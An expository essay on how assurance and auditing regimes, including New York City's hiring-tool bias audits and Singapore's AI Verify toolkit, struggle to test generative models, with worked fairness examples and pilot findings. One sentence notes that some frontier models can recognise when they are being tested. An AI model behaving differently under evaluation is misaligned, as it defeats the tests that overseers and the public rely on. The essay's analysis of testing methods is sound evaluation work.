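# How assurance institutions respond when new technology makes their tests obsolete

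## What assurance tests measure and why generative models upset them

Assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a product or an organisation through audits, tests, certificates and inspections. The term comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it to cover measuring something, evaluating it and communicating the result. A person who buys a kettle or a pacemaker usually can't check it, so they rely on a specialist who can. A field that does this routinely develops its own rules, tests, testers and certificates, which together make up an assurance regime.

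People design tests for the technology that exists at the time. When the technology changes, testers may issue certificates based on measurements that are no longer very informative. Certifiers of secure computers, cryptographic modules and medical devices have all had this problem. Assessors of AI systems encountered it more recently, because they had developed their methods for models that sort cases into categories before models that write text arrived.

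### Who checks, who pays and who relies on the result

Most certifiers share a vocabulary from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17000, which *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains for American readers. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of collecting records and other information and judging how far they meet a set of requirements. Vouching for an object takes a further step, attestation, in which someone reviews the evidence and issues a statement that the object meets the requirements. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer issues it and a certification if an independent third party does. Some regimes add surveillance, repeating some of the checks later so that the statement stays valid.

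In accreditation, a third party attests that a certifier or a laboratory is fit to do its job. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) calls this "checking the checkers". IBM describes a complete chain. ANAB, an American accreditation board, recognised the audit firm Schellman, which audited IBM and certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced an accredited certificate under the same standard. These certificates rest on a process check, a review of how an organisation builds and manages its systems, and do not include a measured error rate for any model.

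Buyers, regulators and the public rely on the results of an assessment, but the organisation being assessed often pays for it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) studied this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in a two-year field experiment, the reports became more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution.

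The AI field has not settled who should pay for assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that philanthropy and the AI companies themselves fund most of them. It lists insurers, regulator-run funds and industry levies as alternatives, but recommends none yet because there is too little evidence. Companies also have influence beyond payment, since an assessor who wants access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

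Readers of a certificate also tend to think it covers more than it does. Auditors call this the expectations gap. The public believes an audit guarantees things like the absence of fraud, but the auditor's mandate is narrower. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element, so a pot that meets the standard can still burn a house down.

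### Testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories or gives it a score. Typical examples are credit scorers and fraud detectors. Assessors have well-developed methods for testing classifiers. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish a technical specification, TS 4213, on measuring classification performance (ISO/IEC, 2022).

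A test suite is the fixed set of measurements, data and pass criteria that a regime applies. To test a classifier, the assessor starts with labelled data, meaning past cases with the right answer attached, and computes the overall accuracy and the error rates for each group of people. The assessor also checks whether small changes to the input flip the decision, and which features of the input drove it.

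A hypothetical lender uses a classifier that reads an application form and outputs "approve" or "reject". An assessor runs the classifier on the original forms of 1,000 past borrowers, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. These borrowers' loans have ended, so the assessor knows who repaid.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Group A, defaulted | 30 | 70 | 100 |
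| Group B, repaid | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Group B, defaulted | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The classifier gets 830 cases right (690 good borrowers approved and 140 bad ones rejected), so its accuracy is 83%. The 60 false approvals cost the lender money, and the 110 false rejections would have denied loans to good borrowers. Among those who repaid, the false rejection rate is 50/500 = 10% in group A and 60/300 = 20% in group B. The standard error on that ten-point gap is about 2.7 points, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

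The same table yields several rival definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Here they are 80% and 67.5%. (Their ratio, 0.84, is what New York City's bias audits for hiring tools call the impact ratio.)
- Equalised odds requires that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that bad borrowers do too. The classifier passes on the bad borrowers, at 30% each, and fails on the good ones, at 90% against 80%.
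- Calibration, in the sense of equal precision, requires that the same share of approved applicants repay. The shares are 94% and 89%.

Earlier researchers established that a model in realistic conditions cannot satisfy several of these measures at once, and the table shows why. Suppose the lender retrains the classifier so that group B's false rejections fall to 30 of 300, with everything else unchanged. Equalised odds now holds exactly. But because a larger share of group A repaid, approval rates still differ (80% for group A and 75% for group B), as does precision (94% and 90%). Somebody therefore has to choose which measure to use, and they need to know what the decision is for to choose sensibly.

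The remaining checks are simple on a form. The assessor raises every stated income by one percent and counts how many decisions flip; perhaps 12 do. To explain a rejection, the assessor changes one field at a time, watches how far the score moves, and might find that two missed payments did most of the damage. (Even this tidy test has a hole in it. The files cover only people to whom the lender once gave a loan, so they hold no evidence on how the people it turned down would have done.)

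### The same task in free text

Now the lender puts a chatbot in front of its applicants. The chatbot runs on a generative model, one that produces open-ended output such as text, images or code. Applicants describe their situation in their own words and receive advice. The assessor turns the 1,000 old files into 1,000 opening messages and reads the replies. Some plainly amount to "apply" and some to "don't". A great many are neither. The chatbot suggests paying off a credit card first, or borrowing half as much, or it asks about a partner's income, or it explains the fees and gets them wrong. For the borrowers who in fact repaid, the count might look like this:

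| | Encouraged | Discouraged | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 250 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Group B, repaid | 120 | 30 | 150 | 300 |

If only clear discouragement counts as a rejection, the false rejection rate is 10% in both groups, so the gap disappears. If everything short of encouragement counts, the rates are 50% and 60%, and the gap is again ten points. Both calculations use the same replies and apply the same rule to both groups. Whether the assessor finds a gap therefore depends on how they define a rejection, a choice they never had to make for the classifier.

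Only the row totals of the original table can still be filled in. The chatbot doesn't approve or reject anyone, so the cells under "approved" and "rejected" are empty, and accuracy, approval rates and precision can't be calculated. Even the row totals are unreliable, because "repaid" records what happened to a loan of £10,000. If the chatbot steers that applicant towards £5,000, the file doesn't show whether they would have repaid the smaller loan. The other checks work little better. One percent more income is a small change, but there is no agreed unit for a small change of wording, and the chatbot may give different answers to the same message. Explanation by feature needs a list of features, which a paragraph of prose doesn't have.

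An assessor could instead instruct the chatbot to answer only "approve" or "reject". *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the research on fairness in large language models (LLMs) works this way. The assessor can then fill in every cell of the table again, but this procedure tests a system that the lender's customers never use.

### The assumptions that fail

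The loan test assumed a fixed list of outputs and a known right answer, and neither assumption holds for the chatbot. The test also relied on three things that are easier to overlook.

The classifier has a single stated purpose, which is to decide on loans. The chatbot will also draft a complaint letter or translate a contract if an applicant asks, and it probably runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. The choice of fairness measure depends on what the decision is for, so an assessor has no basis for choosing one when a model has no particular purpose.

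Assurance tests also depend on a stable version of the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks". The practical obstacles they list include developers updating a model during an evaluation and providers switching to a weaker or compressed version under heavy load without telling anyone. They propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change.

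The last is a test population that resembles the real one. The lender could draw its sample from its own records, but nobody has comparable records of everything people might type into a chatbot, in whatever language. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias gives an example from India, where BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, turned out to have no questions about caste. Local evaluators had to check its question templates by hand, translate them into seven languages and devise new metrics before they could run any experiments. Some frontier models can also recognise when they are being tested, so even a perfectly realistic sample may not show how they behave in use.

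Classifiers never met these conditions perfectly, because borrowers change with the economy and lenders retrain their models. But testing a new classifier on the same 1,000 forms takes minutes. Repeating the chatbot test means reading 1,000 new replies, or having a second model grade them and then checking its grades.

### Whether fairness measures carry over at all

Anthis and colleagues argue that fairness, as researchers rigorously defined it for narrow models, is intractable for general-purpose language models even on a single nontrivial measure, and that better data and methods would not change this.

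Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a model is fair if it never sees the sensitive attribute. Goldman Sachs defended the Apple Card on these grounds after married couples noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits. A lender can delete the gender column from a form, but ordinary text reveals such attributes throughout, and language models can guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing these clues also removes useful information. For example, if a text says that Alice has an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" removes the hint that she went to Brazil.

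Group fairness, the family of measures in the loan example, requires equal ratios within a defined population. A tool that predicts reoffending serves one jurisdiction, and its makers can tune it to the people there. A general-purpose model has no such target population. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and co-workers that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the data distributions it might be applied to. Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want gender removed, while a doctor needs to know about sex and pregnancy. Removing everything that is sensitive in at least one setting would leave the model with little practical use.

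Finally, two models that are each fair can form an unfair system. Even if the lender's credit scorer treats both groups evenly, the system is unfair when the chatbot in front of it talks people in group B out of applying.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, and that new frameworks designed for general-purpose systems might get around it. The Lechner result also applies to classifiers, so the lender's credit scorer would fail too if it had to be fair in every country at once. It avoids this only because the lender uses it in one market for one decision. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from using one system for many purposes and in many places. Free text adds the serious but separate problem of the empty cells.

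The best reply is therefore to specify the application and test that. The lender's chatbot has a purpose and a customer base, even if the underlying model has neither. An assessor can send it pairs of messages that differ only in the applicant's name or dialect and compare the advice. In a pilot, the assessor can count how many people with good credit records in each group go on to apply, and so recover a table with two columns. Anthis and colleagues also recommend context-specific evaluation, so the disagreement is smaller than their title suggests.

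The reply seems right, but acting on it takes a lot of work. Each assessment covers one lender's chatbot rather than the underlying model, so the next company to build on the same model has to start again, and every additional population, use and sensitive attribute multiplies the work. Assessors also need information that they often can't get. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists poor access to information about AI systems among the main barriers for independent assessors, partly because firms worry about commercial confidentiality.

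### Stale tests, empty concepts and six responses

Some tests are only out of date. The lender's files might come from before a recession, or every classifier on the market might score 99% on them, so the test no longer separates good classifiers from bad ones (evaluators call this saturation). In both cases the quantity of interest still exists, and newer files or harder cases will make it measurable again. But the concept of a false rejection rate no longer applies to a chatbot that rejects nobody, so newer files will not help.

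Carnahan and Phelps use water pipes to illustrate the difference between design and performance standards. A design standard that requires copper of a given gauge excludes steel pipes, however good they are. A performance standard that sets the pressure a pipe must withstand applies to steel without any change, which is one reason they prefer performance standards. Error rates are performance standards in this sense, and they work equally well for a hand-written scorecard and a neural network. But even a performance standard makes assumptions about what is being tested. A bursting-pressure test, for example, requires a closed pipe, so it can't be used on an open channel.

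A rough way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether two competent assessors with new data and plenty of money would arrive at the same number. With stale files they would, but with the chatbot one could report no gap and the other a gap of ten points without either making a mistake. The original concern that creditworthy people in group B lose out still stands, and a new test has to measure whether this happens in another way.

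Institutions whose tests fail in either way have six responses open to them, and often combine several:

- Stretching applies the old test to the new technology by reinterpreting its terms, as when an assessor counts discouraging advice as a rejection.
- Exclusion declares the new technology outside the regime's scope, perhaps on the ground that a chatbot only advises.
- A second track sets up separate rules or tests for the new technology beside the old ones.
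- Replacement retires the old tests in favour of new ones.
- A change of object means assessing the maker or the tester in place of the product, as certifiers do under ISO/IEC 42001.
- A lapse occurs when a test stays in force on paper after it has stopped being informative.

Replacing a stale test is the obvious remedy and usually feasible. Stretching the test to cover new technology is riskier than it looks, because the stretched test still produces numbers, and someone reading the certificate can't see that they depend on how the assessor interpreted a word like "rejection".

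ISO/IEC are drafting a separate document, TS 42119-8, for systems that answer written prompts with text. Its methods include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. The draft that ISO/IEC intend as the successor to TS 4213 adds regression, clustering and recommendation to classification, but its stated scope does not include generated text. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit has a similar limit, since it takes tables and images, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*.

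## New York City's bias audit for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. The City Council passed it in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The audit compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. This comparison suits tools that score or sort applicants, but a language model can also summarise their CVs or interview them.

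### What the law covers and requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to an "automated employment decision tool". This is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers such a process only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

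DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines both phrases. Simplified output means a prediction or a classification, and software that only translates or transcribes existing text doesn't count. A tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer who gives a score and a work sample equal weight, however many people the score helps to reject. According to the law firm Proskauer, DCWP widened the definition in the final rule by dropping a clause that had limited it to techniques refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data.

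An employer covered by the law must have had its hiring tool audited within the past year, must publish a summary of the results, and must notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, but the city doesn't approve auditors. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

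Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose tool rejected every woman would comply with the law by publishing that result. The employer would probably be breaking anti-discrimination law, but a different city body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces that in New York.

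### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The rules define three quantities:

- Selection rate = people in a category who advance ÷ people in that category who applied.
- Scoring rate = people in a category who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in that category with a score.
- Impact ratio = the rate for a category ÷ the rate for the category with the highest rate.

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The auditor repeats this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, which comes to 23 categories in DCWP's sample audit of a CV screener. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

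Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule of thumb. DCWP's illustration of a compliant audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Some groups in the illustration have only four people. Even with 100 men and 100 women, a tool that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap as large as 50 against 40 by chance about 15% of the time.

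The scoring rate can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0, which means parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

A commenter on the draft rules objected to relying on impact ratios at all. The commenter argued that a difference in scores between groups is not the same as bias, and that an auditor must also check whether the scores are valid (DCWP, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). For example, a tool that picked applicants by lottery would have excellent impact ratios but be useless for hiring.

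### A language model that scores, summarises or interviews

An employer might give a language model each CV and the job description and ask for a score from 0 to 100. A score is simplified output, so the law applies if the employer gives it enough weight. The auditor can compute scoring rates as for any other tool. The main complication is that a model may give many people the same round number. If 100 of 200 applicants get 80, with 50 above and 50 below, only a quarter are above the median, and the impact ratio depends entirely on who is in that quarter.

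Now the model writes a half-page summary of each application and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The rules exclude translation and transcription but don't mention summaries. The law probably applies if the summary ends with "recommend interview", because that is a recommendation, but probably not if it only describes the applicant, even though the model determines which parts of the applicant's career the recruiter reads about.

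A descriptive summary also contains no scores or selections for the auditor to count. The auditor could extend the test to the recruiter's decisions. The rules offer some support for this, since their example of a selection rate uses applicants selected for interview "after use of an AEDT" (an automated employment decision tool). But the resulting ratio of selection rates would measure the model and the recruiter together. If the summaries tend to omit women's management experience but the recruiter favours women, both sexes can still be selected at the same rate, giving a ratio of 1.0.

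In the third case, the model is a chatbot that interviews applicants. If it scores each of them at the end, the law can apply and the auditor can compute a scoring rate, though the applicants may have answered different questions because the chatbot chooses its own follow-ups. People who quit early have no score, so the calculation leaves them out. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start the interview, every man finishes and 40 women quit. If 50 men and 30 of the remaining 60 women score above the median, both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. Among everyone who started, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.6.

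If the chatbot only passes a transcript to the recruiter, the exclusion for transcription arguably exempts it from the law, although DCWP seems to have intended the exclusion for software that records interviews conducted by people.

### When the prompt or the model changes

An audit is valid for a year. Neither the statute nor the rules require a new audit when the tool changes, or define when a modified tool becomes a different tool. The audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool.

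Suppose an auditor reports in January on the scores a language model gave the previous year's applicants. In February the vendor switches to a newer model, and in March the employer adds a line to the prompt asking for "uninterrupted careers", which could easily lower women's scores. The employer can still rely on the audit until the following January, although the current system produced none of the scores the auditor examined.

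The auditor could run last year's CVs through the new version, which would take little time. But the new scores wouldn't come from real hiring, so they would probably count as "test data" under the rules, and an employer with enough historical data isn't allowed to rely on a test-data audit. The auditor can still add the rerun to the audit, because the required calculations are only a minimum, but the official figures would describe the old version.

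If an employer treats the changed system as a new tool, it may use test data, but it needs a new audit before using the tool. The rules therefore give employers a reason to treat every updated system as the same tool.

### What employers have published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, each a set of results for one tool and one type of job, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers had also overwritten their old reports with new ones.

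The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report that Gerchick and colleagues cite. Not all of that software meets the law's definition, and not all of those companies hire in New York, so the number of missing reports is unknown.

An earlier study by Wright and co-workers, *Null Compliance* (2024), explains why compliance is so hard to establish. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, the study found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, a freedom that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion". When a company has no published audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has concluded that the law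 doesn't apply to it, or uses no such tool. Wright and co-workers named this "null compliance".

Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 reports, 96% were above 0.8. The results look worse in the larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require.

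Missing data makes even the good results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. DCWP forbids auditors to infer the missing details, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the gaps could move each ratio. If s of a group's n known members advanced, and the group of x other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). For example, if 40 of 100 known women advanced and the sex of 20 other applicants is unknown, the women's rate lies between 40/120 (33%) and 60/120 (50%). If the men's rate is fixed at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.0.

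On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being examined, which Gerchick and colleagues concede is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The second figure seems the better guide, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty in a test whose only output is a ratio.

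The source of the data was also a problem. About three quarters of the reports used historical data, which auditors may pool from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16% of reports used test data, for which DCWP sets no standards. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about the tool.

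### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

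Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither count covers companies that published nothing, where the most basic violations would be.

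DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because most test complaints were misrouted and the agency had looked mainly at companies that published audits. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints, demonstrations of tools and technical help from another city department. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

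The city has since changed its enforcement effort more than its test. DCWP's rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the text that took effect in July 2023 as the adopted rule and shows no later amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of algorithmic tools, but only of their effects on the city's own employees and municipal hiring, and leaves Local Law 144 unchanged. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that the AI strategy of DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, emphasises enforcing existing laws. The agency also has more money and staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

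### How much of this generative models caused

Most of the failures so far would have happened without language models. A simple scoring formula raises the same problems, such as missing demographic data, pooled results, an unrealistic median cut-off and employers who decide for themselves whether the law applies. A regulator could fix many of these problems with a public register, version numbers and routine inspections. A language model that scores CVs would then be about as easy to audit as any other scoring tool.

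Stronger enforcement would not help much with summaries or unscored interviews, because the law's definition does not work for them and the auditor has no output to count. The definition may also let an employer avoid the audit by asking the same model for a descriptive paragraph instead of a score, although the model could influence who gets hired just as much.

Generative models worsen an existing problem for the audit, which is that hiring tools change. Vendors retrained classifiers long before 2021, and Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to compare audits from 2023 and 2024 because the reports gave no version numbers. With a generative model, anyone who can edit the prompt can change how the tool treats applicants.

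In practice, the city has left the test in place since generative models arrived. The audit provided little information about many employers' hiring even when the tools were classifiers, so keeping it is less of a lapse than it seems.

### Testing with matched CVs

A different test gives the model two copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters, and a well-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Gerchick and colleagues mention that future laws could require such counterfactual tests, and cite work by Glazko and colleagues (2024) on disability bias in CV screening by GPT models.

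In a hypothetical example, a tester takes 500 real CVs for one type of job and gives each a typically male name and then a typically female one. The model recommends an interview for both versions in 220 pairs and for neither in another 220. In the remaining 60 pairs it recommends only one version, the male one 40 times and the female one 20 times. If names had no effect, these 60 pairs should split about 30 to 30, and a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. The male versions get interviews at a rate of 260/500 = 52% and the female versions at 240/500 = 48%, so the impact ratio is 0.92. This is well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires, even though the model treats some otherwise identical applicants differently because of their names.

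Conversely, a model that marks down every career break may score the same résumé equally under a man's or a woman's name and still reject far more women, because more women have taken breaks. An auditor would want both a matched test and an impact ratio, since only the impact ratio can detect this disparity.

The matched test is practical for language models because the tester assigns the names, so nobody has to ask applicants for their race or sex. The tester can also repeat all 1,000 runs whenever the vendor changes the model. The test also works for summaries, because independent readers can rate the two versions without seeing the names. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that interviews applicants, because someone has to play the same applicant twice and the two conversations may diverge after the first question.

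Names are imperfect signals because they also suggest age and class, and a CV that mentions a women's football team reveals the applicant's sex whatever the name. A model can also give different answers to the same CV, so the tester should resubmit some CVs unchanged to see how often the recommendation changes.

Under the city's current rules, a matched test would count as test data. An employer could offer it as the main evidence for a new tool, but once the tool had assessed enough real applicants, the test could only supplement the historical data.

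## Singapore's AI Verify toolkit

AI Verify is an open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, launched a trial version with the data protection regulator in May 2022. The code became public on 7 June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. IMDA set up the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, that year to develop testing tools with industry.

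Companies use AI Verify voluntarily, either on their own or with an outside tester. Like New York's bias audit, the original toolkit had no pass mark and suited models that output a category or a number. Singapore has kept adding tests since generative models arrived, while New York has not changed its audit.

### What the original toolkit computes

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a primer from the time of the release, says the toolkit worked for classification models and for regression models, which predict a number such as a house price. It gives "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs" as a limitation.

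The toolkit covers eleven principles but has technical tests for only three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. The user supplies a dataset and the model as a saved file (as described for a later version in AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*). The software examines only the model's predictions.

The fairness test computes error rates for each group and compares them. For the hypothetical lender, these include the false rejection rates and the share of rejected borrowers who repaid (50/120 = 42% in group A and 60/130 = 46% in group B). The test needs columns for the group and the right answer, and a prediction that is either right or wrong.

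For explainability, the toolkit offers three methods:

- Partial dependence shows how the average prediction moves with one feature. The toolkit sets every applicant's income to £20,000, leaves the other columns alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this at £30,000 and so on. Some of the resulting applicants are implausible, such as someone with a £20,000 income and a £900,000 mortgage.
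- Accumulated local effects reduce this problem by working in small intervals. The toolkit takes only people who earn, say, £20,000 to £22,000, moves their income from one end of the interval to the other and records the average change in the prediction. It then adds up the changes across all the intervals.
- Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a single prediction among the features. Suppose the average score is 0.60. Knowing only an applicant's income raises the prediction to 0.70, knowing only about their missed payments lowers it to 0.40, and knowing both gives 0.45. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.075. The missed payments get −0.225, and the two values add up to the total change of −0.15.

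The robustness test compares the model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on altered data. For tabular data, the toolkit makes the alterations with a boundary attack, an algorithm that starts from an input the model gets wrong and moves it step by step towards a real case while the model's answer stays wrong. The final input is almost identical to the real case but gets a different decision. For images, the toolkit applies corruptions such as blur.

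These methods depend on the form of the data. Software can hold a table's columns fixed or change them slightly, and it can blur an image by a measured amount because an image is a grid of numbers. Free text lacks this structure, as the lender's chatbot showed. The toolkit also needs a model file, which many companies don't have because they rent a language model over the internet.

The process checks consist of 85 criteria in eleven checklists, one for each principle. They are the toolkit's only check on principles such as accountability, data governance and human oversight. Each item in the *AI Verify testing framework* describes an outcome, the steps towards it and the evidence, often a document, that would show the company took those steps. The company marks each step as completed or not.

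### Separate tests for language models

IMDA launched Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models, in May 2024. According to OECD's *Project Moonshot*, it combines manual and automated red teaming with benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a scoring method. A primer from AI Verify Foundation (2024) shows the two toolkits side by side. It lists a process checklist and the three technical tests for traditional models, and benchmarks and red teaming but no process checklist for language models.

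Moonshot grades an application's test results. In the example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user tests whether an application discloses data it should protect. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the replies, and Moonshot converts the final score into a grade from A to E. A grade looks more like a verdict than anything in the original toolkit, but no rule sets a minimum grade for release.

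A year later, on 29 May 2025, IMDA extended the process checks to generative AI, keeping the same eleven principles. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) announced two other publications that day, a draft guide to testing generative applications and the findings of a pilot in which outside firms did such testing.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

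The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the pilot's design and lessons. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model, and process checks did not count as testing. The application had to be in use or being prepared for use. Twelve of the applications served the organisations' own staff and five served external users.

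The testers had to choose risks, metrics, data and a way of judging the output. Inaccuracy was the most common risk, in 15 applications. Breaches of rules specific to the use and unsafe content followed, with nine each. The metrics varied much more. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one metric was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. For MIND Interview's candidate-screening tool, the testing firm Fairly AI used impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, the calculation New York requires.

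Suitable test data was the hardest thing to find, and 13 of the 17 participants called finding it a major challenge. Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used application-specific data for nine, red-teamed seven and ran standard benchmarks on only five. Most used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Based on this experience, AI Verify Foundation recommended that companies test the risks that matter in their own context, expect to have to create test data, look inside the application as well as at its output, and use language models as judges "with skill and caution".

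### Testing a hospital's summariser

Changi General Hospital has an application that summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations based on industry guidelines. The main risk was that it would give a wrong fact or recommendation for an individual patient. The testing firm, Softserve, used historical patient records, which needed some new annotation before software could check the summaries against them. Softserve treated a medical expert's reading of each record as the correct answer.

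The default test scores the final summary's quality by comparing it with the expert's version, but a good score can hide a serious error. Suppose a colonoscopy report contains ten important facts, and the summary gets nine right but says the patient had two polyps instead of three. If all the facts count equally, the summary scores 90%, even though the number of polyps may determine when the patient should come back. The AI Verify Foundation itself uses the polyp count as an example of an error that can invalidate a good score.

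Softserve added two tests inside the application. One checked the facts the model had extracted against the expert's list. The other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree behind the guideline and compared the outcome with the recommendation. Both used ordinary Python scripts, so they didn't depend on a language model's judgement.

In the polyp example, the first of these tests fails. If the application recommends the interval that would be right for two polyps, the second test passes, and the developers know that the application misread the report. If the facts were right but the recommendation didn't follow from them, the developers would look at the guideline step instead. IMDA and the foundation didn't ask for access to the pilot's test results, so their main report explains how Softserve tested the summariser but doesn't give its error rate. The pilot is therefore good evidence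 that outside firms can test such applications, but it provides very weak evidence about how well the applications work.

### Language models as judges

Testers used a language model as a judge for 14 of the 17 applications, because people can't read thousands of replies. The judge receives a prompt containing the criteria, the user's question, the application's reply and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score or a label. Unlike a rule that counts matching words, it can recognise that "a feline snoozes on the couch" means the same as "the cat sleeps on the sofa".

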